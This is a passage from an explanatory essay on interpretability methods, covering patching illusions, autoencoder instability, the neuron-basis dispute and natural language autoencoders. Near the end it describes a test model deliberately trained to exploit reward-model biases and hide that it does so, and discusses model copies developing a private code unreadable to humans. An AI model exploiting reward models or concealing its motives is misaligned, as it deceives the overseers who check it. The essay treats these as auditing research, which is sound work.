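Simple maps can mislead too, although allowing only simple maps seems a sensible precaution, especially as Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown a causal variable to be non-linear. For example, suppose that a layer contains two numbers, neither of which the model uses to add. The first, the unread number, is 2 for sums with a carry and −2 for sums without one, but no later layer uses it. The second, the dormant number, is 0 for every ordinary sum, but if it were negative, the later layers would lower the answer by ten.

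A researcher now swaps the position along the diagonal direction (1,1), which amounts to swapping the total of the two numbers. The activation is (2,0) for 27 + 64 and (−2,0) for 18 + 11, so the total has to fall from 2 to −2. Moving along the diagonal means subtracting the same amount from both numbers:

(2,0) − (2,2) = (0,−2)

The dormant number is now negative, and the model outputs 81, as the school method predicts. The patch has used the unread number to change the dormant one, but without the patch, the unread number never affects it.

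Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a direction the network uses may extend partly into a region that later layers ignore, so a patch that changes something in that region is not necessarily misleading.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even without unread or dormant numbers. It arises when one direction separates the inputs, another changes the output, and the network does not normally connect them. If the inputs form tight enough clusters, a linear map can always connect the two directions. The paper demonstrates this on a 1-billion-weight Pythia model, using a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Swaps along the learned direction still changed the verb as the rule requires.

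The carry was a more serious candidate because a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed it as a plausible feature. Rotations had failed to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. A slightly more flexible map, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, made the swaps work. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be aligned in a control case, where the feature was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A model needs that feature to choose the verb form. The supposed carry could also change answers by amounts other than ten.

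Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently hardly needs the dimensions from the map to add, although swapping them can make it behave as if it had received a different carry. It may still record a carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form. *Parasite Features* also concedes that the small drop is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for a missing part.

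### When other parts make up for the loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such compensation in a 7-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In the examples they show, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which would encourage backups to develop, but this model was not trained that way.

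As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the score of the right answer and the effect of removing the layer disagree as measures of its importance, though both are reasonable. Suppose a layer adds 5 points to the score, but removing it makes a later layer add 3 points more than usual. The score then falls by only 2. McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done. In the tiny network with two paths, which is an extreme case, removing either node alone changes nothing.

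Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that nothing switches on when this happens. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the models' ability to separate them. They then varied the dose on these main neurons and measured the contribution E of other parts further on. Within the normal range of activations, it followed a straight line:

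E = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant for each part and γ is how strongly the part responds to the main neurons. A part with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 at the normal dose of 1, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 1. Someone who sees only these two results may think the part started compensating for the main neurons, but it followed the same rule at both doses.

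Of 81 parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were such counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, seven of the ten components that Ahmad and colleagues could test on a task involving names also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

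This is good evidence, at least on these tasks, against the idea that the network has spare parts that become active only when another part fails. Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates for links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Their finding does not make simple ablation reliable either, because if the other parts respond in proportion to the dose, a component's measured importance depends on the replacement value the researcher chose.

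Other choices can also change the result. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers found different circuits depending on minor details of the experiment. The choice of map had a similar effect in the cases above. The small network seemed to lose its comparisons in the third layer when researchers used rotations, but to keep them when they used non-linear maps. In Llama, researchers found a working carry only when they used two slightly more flexible coordinates. Repeating an experiment exactly would not reveal that another reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion.

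### What a successful swap supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. A probe supports a claim about correlation. Patching supports a claim about what happens, on average, when someone makes a certain change on certain inputs. In their terms, it identifies a sufficient "control handle" on the behaviour, but does not show that the behaviour needs that part or that no other part would do. Applied to a part of a model that adds, the distinctions look like this:

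| Claim about the part | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing it can turn 91 into 81 | The swap does this on the tested sums |
| The model needs it to add | Ordinary sums go wrong without it, whichever replacement value researchers use |
| No other part does the same job | Changes to other parts, alone and in combination, reveal no second path |
| It records the carry | It differs between sums with and without a carry, and the model normally uses that same difference to choose the tens digit |
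| The model adds by the school method | The same map predicts the results of swaps on unfamiliar sums, and rival algorithms do not |

A successful swap establishes only the claim in the top row. A failed swap counts against the proposed algorithm in combination with that map, though another map might have succeeded.

Joshi and colleagues think the hardest claims to support are those about a single case, such as how a model would have answered a particular prompt if one activation had been different. Complete access helps more here than they allow. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at once, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change. As Joshi and colleagues say, the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, and the right choice depends on the question being asked. In the example of the layer that adds 5 points, removing it takes away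 exactly 5 points if the later layers keep their original outputs, and exactly 2 if they can change in response.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They judged this partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure does not mean that half of the findings are wrong. In a typical case, a paper calls a set of components "the" circuit for refusing harmful requests, but its experiments show only that changing those components altered refusals on the tested prompts.

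## Is agreement between methods evidence? The dispute over single neurons

Researchers can't tell whether a result depends on their method by repeating the experiment exactly, so they usually try a different method. In Hacking's example, biologists saw the same dense bodies in cells under a light microscope and an electron microscope. The two microscopes form images by unrelated physical processes, one using light and the other a beam of electrons, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false spots in the same places.

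The argument requires the errors to be unrelated. Suppose that each of two methods gives a false result in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both methods are wrong together in

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1% of cases, and three such methods in 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each method's errors come from an assumption they all share. When the assumption fails, in 5% of cases, every method goes wrong at once. Adding a third method, or a tenth, can't bring the figure below 5%.

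Weber's bars illustrate both situations. The heat in one bar was unrelated to the heat in the other, but the same faulty program compared their records, and using separate bars did not protect against the program's errors.

### Sources of shared error

Methods for reading a network often start from the same activations. In physics this would be a serious weakness, because any fault in a recording would affect every analysis of it. Activations are exact, so the main danger is that the methods share assumptions. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a larger set, and an ordinary probe also looks for a direction. If a network stored some property in another form, both methods might still describe it with directions and agree only because they share that assumption.

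Two autoencoders may also agree because they have the same penalty. For example, both would divide (3,1) into French and legal prose rather than French and a formal tone, whichever division the later layers respond to.

Méloux and colleagues note that probes, autoencoders, causal analyses and feature attribution (which scores parts of an input by their importance) can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. Several methods could therefore agree about a network that has learned nothing. Sharing data doesn't guarantee agreement. The same paper cites a brain-imaging study in which groups asking the same question got different results from one dataset.

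It makes little sense, then, to call two analyses independent without saying which error they are independent of.

| What differs between two analyses | What agreement helps to rule out | What both may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | The luck of the starting values | The penalty, the choice of text, the assumption that features are directions |
| The text | A pattern peculiar to one collection | Any assumption of the method |
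| The method | An error that only one method makes | Assumptions common to both, such as linearity |
| The research team | Slips in the code, or one team's hopes for a result | Whatever both teams took from the same earlier work |

### What changes with the seed

Changing the seed is the mildest of these tests, and sparse autoencoders do poorly on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the penalty described earlier were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of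 the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

This is still far more agreement than chance would produce, since two lists of random directions would have almost nothing in common. But about 92,000 entries would have been different with another random seed, which is a strong reason not to treat an autoencoder's list as *the* features of a network. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the list is a useful way to divide the activations but is neither exhaustive nor universal.

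Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling.

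Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not just noise. In artificial data with known features, autoencoders trained with different seeds could find the right small subspace, such as a plane, but divided it into different directions. For example, suppose a network represents the hour of the day by a point on a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with directions for 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another with directions for 2, 6 and 10. The two lists have no direction in common, but both span the same plane. Whether the autoencoders agree therefore depends on whether the researcher counts different directions within the same plane as a disagreement.

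An autoencoder's good performance doesn't show that its features can be trusted. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data and concludes that those which behave alike need not contain the same features. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers over a similar problem, because they failed to agree with one another.

Even perfect agreement would not have been proof. Agreement is better evidence that a feature is there than that the methods have found every feature. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations, three types of autoencoder missed most of the known directions and found mainly those that occurred often. Someone who saw three methods return similar lists might have thought the lists were complete.

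### A neuron for cats and cars

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, contributed a lot to that impression. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example of polysemanticity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

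The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so unrelated features share a neuron. If that is right, the mix of features in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study the network.

Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, withdrew this reading in an October 2026 essay, in which he argues that he and others misread the evidence. He had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, a startup that builds tools to explain how AI models behave. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

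According to 高, the old reading came from a fault in feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron's activation as large as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many images of cats and dogs, so the program's shortcuts to a high activation left stray whiskers and fur in the images it produced, and people took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activations that real images produce. They also looked at what inhibits the neuron most, which earlier researchers had largely ignored.

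The strongest part of this evidence is that round shapes inhibit the neuron. Nobody would predict this from "cat faces and car fronts", but "V shape" could explain it, since roundness is a natural opposite of a V. However, "V shape" is broad enough to fit many pictures after the fact. The original description also mentioned cat legs, and someone would need to check whether those pictures contain a V or whether the neuron also detects something else.

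The other famous example was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and interpreted it as a car feature hidden among unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He reports that his team traced the signals, switched parts off, and concluded that the "dog neurons" respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, as cars and dogs often do. He says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another.

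### Why the last layer looked like a tangle

When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to him. Reinterpreting two examples would not explain why the network's deeper layers seemed so jumbled. He now thinks problems with the architecture, meaning the way the layers fit together, made the later layers "overflow", and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

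Cammarata's main evidence is a set of improved versions of InceptionV1, with the same size and training data as the original but with design changes that engineers later introduced to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of their last-layer neurons easy to interpret. That figure doesn't apply to the original, whose architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He says that even there, the least legible neurons have spread into neighbouring subjects rather than random ones.

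He calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect others, each related to the one before. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same neurons. Cammarata tested this by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining from scratch. He chose a layer that signals can't bypass. He reports that all ten neurons were interpretable and that each responded to a broader range of things. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. He also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and describes the same pattern, with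 one neuron for cars in a small network and several for particular kinds of car in a large one.

This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons is enough to cause arbitrary packing. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because sharing a neuron works well when features are rare, as Shi and colleagues showed, and curves and circles appear in almost every photograph. A language model would be a better place to look, since it has to store a huge number of facts that rarely come up.

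For language models, Cammarata has only preliminary figures. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about nine poles in ten do essentially one thing, often with minor extensions. About 7% combine two connected tasks, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on how far someone looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

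Other researchers had reached similar conclusions before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into clearer parts and revealed curve detectors that no single neuron shows. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a network may have mostly legible neurons and also contain features that only a combination of neurons reveals.

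### The follow-ups of November 2026

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the highest or lowest 3%.

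Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does in these strong cases by tracing which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because even a description that is much too broad can exclude most random text. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do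 with a vague description. The writer and the judge were both language models and might share blind spots, but their predictions can be checked against the recorded activations.

The paper also compares neurons with random directions, which is the right control for this claim. A random direction mixes many neurons, and nothing in the architecture singles it out. If the procedure also found one main role and a short description for random directions, the result would reflect the procedure more than the neurons. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore more informative than the 95%.

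In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, and they read that vector with the Jacobian lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

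One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, adds the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The neuron is polysemantic by the 2020 test because these subjects are unrelated, but it has a single job by Shone and Dunlap's test. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't include "John".

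Their figure of 1% is therefore compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it suggests that the observation was less damaging than people thought, provided the lens reads the neuron's output correctly. Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

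Neurons were also useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that they detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

### Objections, and who has a stake

Several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments to MIT Technology Review and elsewhere. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who had also worked on estimating rare outputs, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and he thought the essay gave the public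 an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but saw no reason to change his general view of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his objection that it stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts defends this kind of research in his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that deep causal theories lead to new techniques. "Hunch" was a reasonable word in October, when Cammarata himself called his own essay a working hypothesis. The word fits less well now that Tigges and colleagues have published experiments. Potts's other point still applies, because a list of neurons with one job each does not explain what they do together.

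The 6502 is an extreme case of this, since every transistor has one clear job, yet a list of those jobs would not mention addition. Neurons that stand for V shapes or the name John are much more informative than transistors. Still, Hilton's 0.01% is a rough judgment of how much of a model's working people can explain, while Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that seem to have one main job, so the two figures can hardly measure the same thing.

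*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a good description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand how the model processes one token.

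The group also questioned whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective because of the router. In two such models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and they caution that its router depends much less on which token it receives. They did find that the share of that model's active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when they include an always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

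Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because legible networks would make its services more valuable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI was interested in buying the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. These interests are a reason to want confirmation from people with nothing to gain, though they don't make Cammarata wrong.

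The follow-ups provide only some of that. Cammarata co-wrote the paper by Tigges and colleagues. Shone and Dunlap used a different method at a different organisation, so their result is the stronger confirmation of the two, although Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. The work of Arora and colleagues came out before the essay. Many of these models are open, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the experiments on the same weights, as inneratom-ai did.

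### What changed after 2020

Nobody in this dispute has questioned the activations themselves. For a given photograph, neuron 4e:55 still has the same value, apart from rounding, as when Olah and colleagues described it. But the tools, the networks being studied and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable have all changed, often at the same time.

| Claim | Network | Tools | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
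| The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes (Cammarata) | The original InceptionV1 | Images closer to real ones, and a search for what inhibits the neuron | A shape can be the neuron's meaning, as well as an object |
| 99–100% of last-layer neurons are interpretable (Cammarata) | Improved versions of InceptionV1 | Better images than in 2020 | The neuron is easy to interpret |
| About 90% of poles have one main job (Cammarata) | A modern language model | Better automatic audits | Each pole counts separately, and related offshoots are allowed |
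| Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) | Modern language models | The Jacobian lens | What the neuron adds counts, whatever makes it fire |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore does not measure progress in any one of these. To separate them, someone could apply the old tools to the improved networks and the new tools to the original, with the same people judging all the results by one standard. For vision, we already have a partial answer. 高 reports that the new tools make many more neurons in the original InceptionV1 interpretable, while Cammarata still finds its deep layers messy, so both the tools and the architecture seem to matter.

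A looser standard isn't necessarily worse. "V shape" may be a better description than "cats and cars", just as "mammal" describes whales and bats better than a list of both. But if researchers may choose the standard after seeing the neuron, they can find a common thread in almost anything. They could group cats with cars, for example, because headlights resemble eyes or because both are found in driveways.

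### Results that would decide between the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization differ most clearly in which things should share a neuron. If a network groups unrelated things because they rarely occur together, many groupings should work about equally well, and retraining from another seed should produce different ones. Cats might share a neuron with cars in one network and with ladders in the next. If neurons develop by generalising, the things that share a neuron should have something in common in every network, even if the particular things differ. To test this, judges could compare groups taken from neurons with groups that a computer assembled at random, without knowing which are which.

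Researchers could choose test pictures for the V-shape neuron before looking at its activations. Cammarata's account predicts a strong response to a V of folded paper and a weak one to the flat front of a bus, while "cat faces and car fronts" predicts roughly the reverse. Correct predictions on such pictures would be better evidence than any number of examples that people picked because the neuron responded to them.

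The strongest evidence for superposition would be a circuit of a kind that Cammarata says nobody has found more than once. Researchers would have to show that a network spreads one feature over unrelated neurons, that later neurons respond to that particular combination, and that disrupting the combination changes the network's answer. Several such circuits in modern models would be hard to explain as generalization. Failing to find any would be weaker evidence against superposition, since nobody can search every combination of neurons.

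Weak activations also need closer study. Tigges and colleagues could remove most of them with little harm to the model on average, but an average can hide the complete loss of something the model rarely uses. If removing weak activations mainly destroys knowledge of rare facts, those facts may depend on many neurons at once, and a description of each neuron's strongest activations would miss them.

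The 90% figure is easier to check, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study that tests it directly. The study would be most useful if the labellers also received random directions and autoencoder features without knowing which was which. The result may be mixed, with most of the common features on single neurons and many rare ones spread across several. Cammarata also regards it as an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

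## Can a method be calibrated when the true reading is unknown?

A study of how people label neurons can show whether they agree on a description, but not whether it is correct, because nobody knows the correct descriptions for a language model's neurons. People calibrate an instrument by testing it on cases where they know the answer, and then trust its readings where they don't.

Calibrating a method on known cases works only if the new case resembles them in every respect that affects the instrument. A kitchen scale that is right for a kilogram of flour should also be right for a kilogram of sugar, because it responds only to weight. Weber's critics had a harder case to make, because a pulse of energy might affect a detector differently from a gravitational wave. The accuracy of a method for reading networks may depend on the network's size, how it was trained, or how neatly its functions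 are split among its parts, and nobody has a complete list of these factors.

Jonas and Kording studied a chip because its engineers already knew how it worked. For neural networks, researchers get ground truth (a correct answer known independently of the method being tested) by compiling a program into weights, working out a circuit by hand, or training a model to behave in a way they have chosen.

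### Networks compiled from programs

The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every part is for. These weights look quite unlike what ordinary training produces. InterpBench reduces the difference with a collection of networks trained to match the compiled ones part by part.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 parts of 84 such networks. At each position in a text, one network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An early part marks each x, and a later part averages the marks. Khan and colleagues gave AI agents the relevant parts of each network and some example inputs and outputs. The agents had to find out by experiment what each part does.

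The best agent chose the correct label from five options for 79% of the parts, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The best agent at naming a network's overall task got 83% right. Written descriptions of the parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually made reasonable guesses but went wrong when testing them. For example, GPT-5.4's code ran without errors only 52% of the time.

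These networks are tidier than ordinary ones. On average, fewer than two parts do the whole task, and the training penalises contributions from any other part. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so an ordinary model may contain second paths to the same answer, or parts that counteract others, which this benchmark doesn't include. Khan and colleagues also tried two agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model. One agent described eight of the ten parts correctly, and the other described six correctly and three partly correctly. But the answer key came from other researchers' published analysis, so the agents might have remembered it instead of working out the circuit themselves.

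### Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers worked out how the small clock-arithmetic network calculates, but they can't yet do this for a whole language model. They have described circuits for a few narrow tasks, such as predicting an end year later than the start year. To test a proposed circuit, they keep its parts running, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and score how closely the output probabilities match those of the full model.

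In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score identifies the better circuit. They took four circuits that people had found in language models, plus ten from InterpBench, and made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some parts for others. For each pair of rivals, they compared the circuits' scores with how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts.

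When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two rival circuits higher in 4% to 8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. When the replacements were zeros, it did so in 53% of pairs on the task with years, no better than chance. In those pairs, the circuits ranked higher matched the model's answers about 26 percentage points less often than the circuits ranked below them. Among circuits proposed by automatic search methods, the score ranked 13% to 24% of pairs wrongly, even with replacements from other prompts. Geng and colleagues then restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs, which reversed the ranking in 96. The artificial signals were therefore at least part of the cause.

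A circuit found by hand is a weaker answer key than a compiled program, because people found it using interventions like the ones under test. Geng and colleagues don't assume that the published circuit is always the best. They judge a circuit by whether its answers match the model's, but a match doesn't show that the circuit reaches those answers by the same steps.

### Models with a planted secret

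The third source of ground truth is a model that researchers have deliberately changed. For example, they train a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Anyone who claims to read the model's activations should be able to find the word.

Anthropic uses a more elaborate case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover the motive itself, not just a symptom such as adding chocolate to recipes.

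A planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Researchers usually plant it by training the model intensively on a single behaviour, which might leave an unusually clear trace. They also know what the secret is, so they can tell which layer to read and what counts as success.

### From an activation to a paragraph

Researchers have used both kinds of planted secret to test a method that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it in May 2026. They train a natural language autoencoder as follows:

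1. They run text through the model they want to study, the target, and save its activations at one layer. The target itself never changes.
2. They make two copies of the target. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads the paragraphs and produces a vector.
3. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, therefore reads the original text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce such guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses.
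4. They then stop using the guesses. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and training favours the descriptions that lead closest to the original activation. The reconstructor learns at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier way of writing.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

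1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than the constant guess. The guesses in step 3 score between 0.3 and 0.4, and step 4 raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This works even if nobody knows the right description, because the activation provides the test. But the test compares one vector with another, and doesn't directly measure what people want to know, which is whether the sentences produced between the two vectors are true.

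### How false text can rebuild an activation

The two copies could develop a private code. If "the" at the start of a paragraph came to mean French and "a" came to mean German, the reconstructor could score well while human readers learned nothing. In early experiments without step 3, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstruction score rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by shuffling their paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, which would be surprising if the exact wording carried hidden information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found no private code in a publicly released autoencoder for a smaller model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, attributes the absence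 of a code to the penalty in step 4 and predicts different results without it.

False details are a more serious problem. Suppose the activation is (3,1), and the reconstructor turns "Korean history" into (2.8,1), giving a squared error of 0.04. If the verbalizer adds the name of a king whom the text never mentions, the result might be (2.9,1.1), which lowers the error to 0.02 because the king is part of Korean history.

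Something like this happened when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction the most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that was not in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication from the MATS research programme in summer 2026, found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were right, but only 28% of its claims about names and 24% of its claims about details.

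The replication also tested whether an autoencoder could score well while producing false text. In step 3, the researchers asked Claude for false statements instead of its best guesses. The resulting autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal version's claims were plausible, down from 21% before step 4. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and the researchers used little training data, so these rates may not hold for Claude. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can score well even when its text is almost entirely false.

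The researchers suggest that much of the score may come from the last paragraph, which describes the most recent token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when it was supposed to make everything up. An autoencoder that started from last paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a general reason to expect this. A description may say that an activation goes with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the reconstructor can rebuild it even if the second part is false. People want the second part because it describes what the activation does.

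Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test selected the candidate closest to the real activation. It selected the real description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a rewritten version with one false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it selected the real description only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%, which is chance. This method should have an advantage over a human reader, because it uses the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and can compare each description with the real activation.

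### Scores on questions with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative during training, using five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark always picks out the right answer or always a wrong one, and the description has to reveal which. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little; one score went from 83% to 86%. They point out that a model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the method finds anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

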